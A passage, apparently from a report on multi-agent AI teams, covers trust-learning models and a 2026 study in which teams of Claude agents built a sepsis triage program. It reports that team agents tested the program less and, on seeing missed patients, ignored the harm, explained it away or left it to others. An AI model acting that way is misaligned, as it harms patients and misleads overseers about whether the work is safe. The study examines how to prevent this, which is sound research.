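Agents don't reason about anyone's reliability, but they gradually consult the accurate ones more often. In a typical run of 1,000 rounds, the correlation between how often others consulted an agent and how many claims it classified correctly rose to about 0.81. When the agents pooled their tickets, so that each could draw on everyone's experience, the community identified its best judges faster and more accurately.

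Pooling did no harm here, probably because the agents never changed their own answers. A lucky agent could gain a reputation, but its mistakes couldn't spread to the others as they did in Huang's model. Douven and Kriegeskorte also report that consulting others improved the agents' accuracy, but that result is much weaker because they credited each agent with the better of the two answers after revealing the truth. The improvement could therefore never be negative, and even a randomly chosen informant would have produced some. It was largest near the start, when the agents had learned little about whom to consult.

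These agents learn whom to trust because they find out the truth in every round without having to check it. In a team, somebody has to do that checking, and Douven and Kriegeskorte leave out even the resources used in asking. Their method would help the knowledge-base agent little, because it gets no such feedback on the figures it files.

A group's accuracy also depends on what its agents send each other. Assaad compared groups that shared their evidence, averaged their degrees of belief, or exchanged yes-or-no reports. Sharing evidence or averaging generally made a group more accurate than no communication at all, while yes-or-no reports generally made it less accurate. In that model, an agent counts each report as a new test result, even though a neighbour may send the same opinion round after round. A receiver that traced reports to their sources would avoid some of this double counting.

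### Who does the checking in a team

A check can be worthwhile for a team even when it isn't for any one agent. Suppose that five agents rely on the same knowledge-base entry, that each would lose 20 if it were false, and that whoever checks it loses 5. If the entry has a 0.88 probability of being true, each agent's expected loss from not checking is only 2.4, so none of them has enough reason to check. But the team's expected loss is 12, so somebody should.

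Agents in *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) left checks undone for a different reason: they kept to their assigned jobs. The paper compared single agents with teams of a manager and eight coders, all running the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, which is fatal in the scenario if missed. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient below a limit. No program could do both, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up.

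A model's behaviour on its own is a poor guide to how a team of its copies will behave. With Claude Mythos Preview, programs built by teams caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than programs built by a single agent. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models.

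In the transcripts, agents in the sepsis teams ran the finished program on real data less often than single agents did, so they less often saw that it was missing patients. When they did see it, they were less likely to try to fix the problem and more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to someone else. This may be why the teams did worse. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but the difference shrank to 4 points once the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. The researchers observed these behaviours without controlling them, so this doesn't prove that less checking caused the gap. On the news task, the same behaviours explained little of the gap between single agents and teams.

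Having the agents review each other's work didn't reliably help. Srinivasan and colleagues tried giving each coder its own reviewer, having the coders review one another, and having the manager review everything, each with and without instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. On the sepsis task, even telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety didn't close the gap. They got much better results by making one coder the safety lead, responsible for making sure the finished system was safe and allowed to change any file to do so.

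| Arrangement | Sepsis task: gain in safety score over the ordinary team | News task: gain over the ordinary team |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One agent working alone | 24 points | 12 points |
| Team with a group chat | 13 points | 4 points |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 points | 2 points |
| Team with a written safety document | 15 points | 5 points |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 32 points | 9 points |

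The gains from the group chat on the sepsis task and from the lead on the news task were too uncertain to count as evidence of an effect. Combining the lead and the document was the most reliable arrangement. The document seems to have worked by making the agents more cautious, since it didn't get them to test more. All of these teams ran Claude models, so other companies' models might respond differently.

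The results support naming one agent to check the facts that the whole team relies on, and having it weigh the resources a check uses against the losses an error would cause the whole team. The compliance agent could do this for the audit. It would need permission to open the dataset and correct the knowledge base, because the safety lead in the experiment could fix the errors it found.
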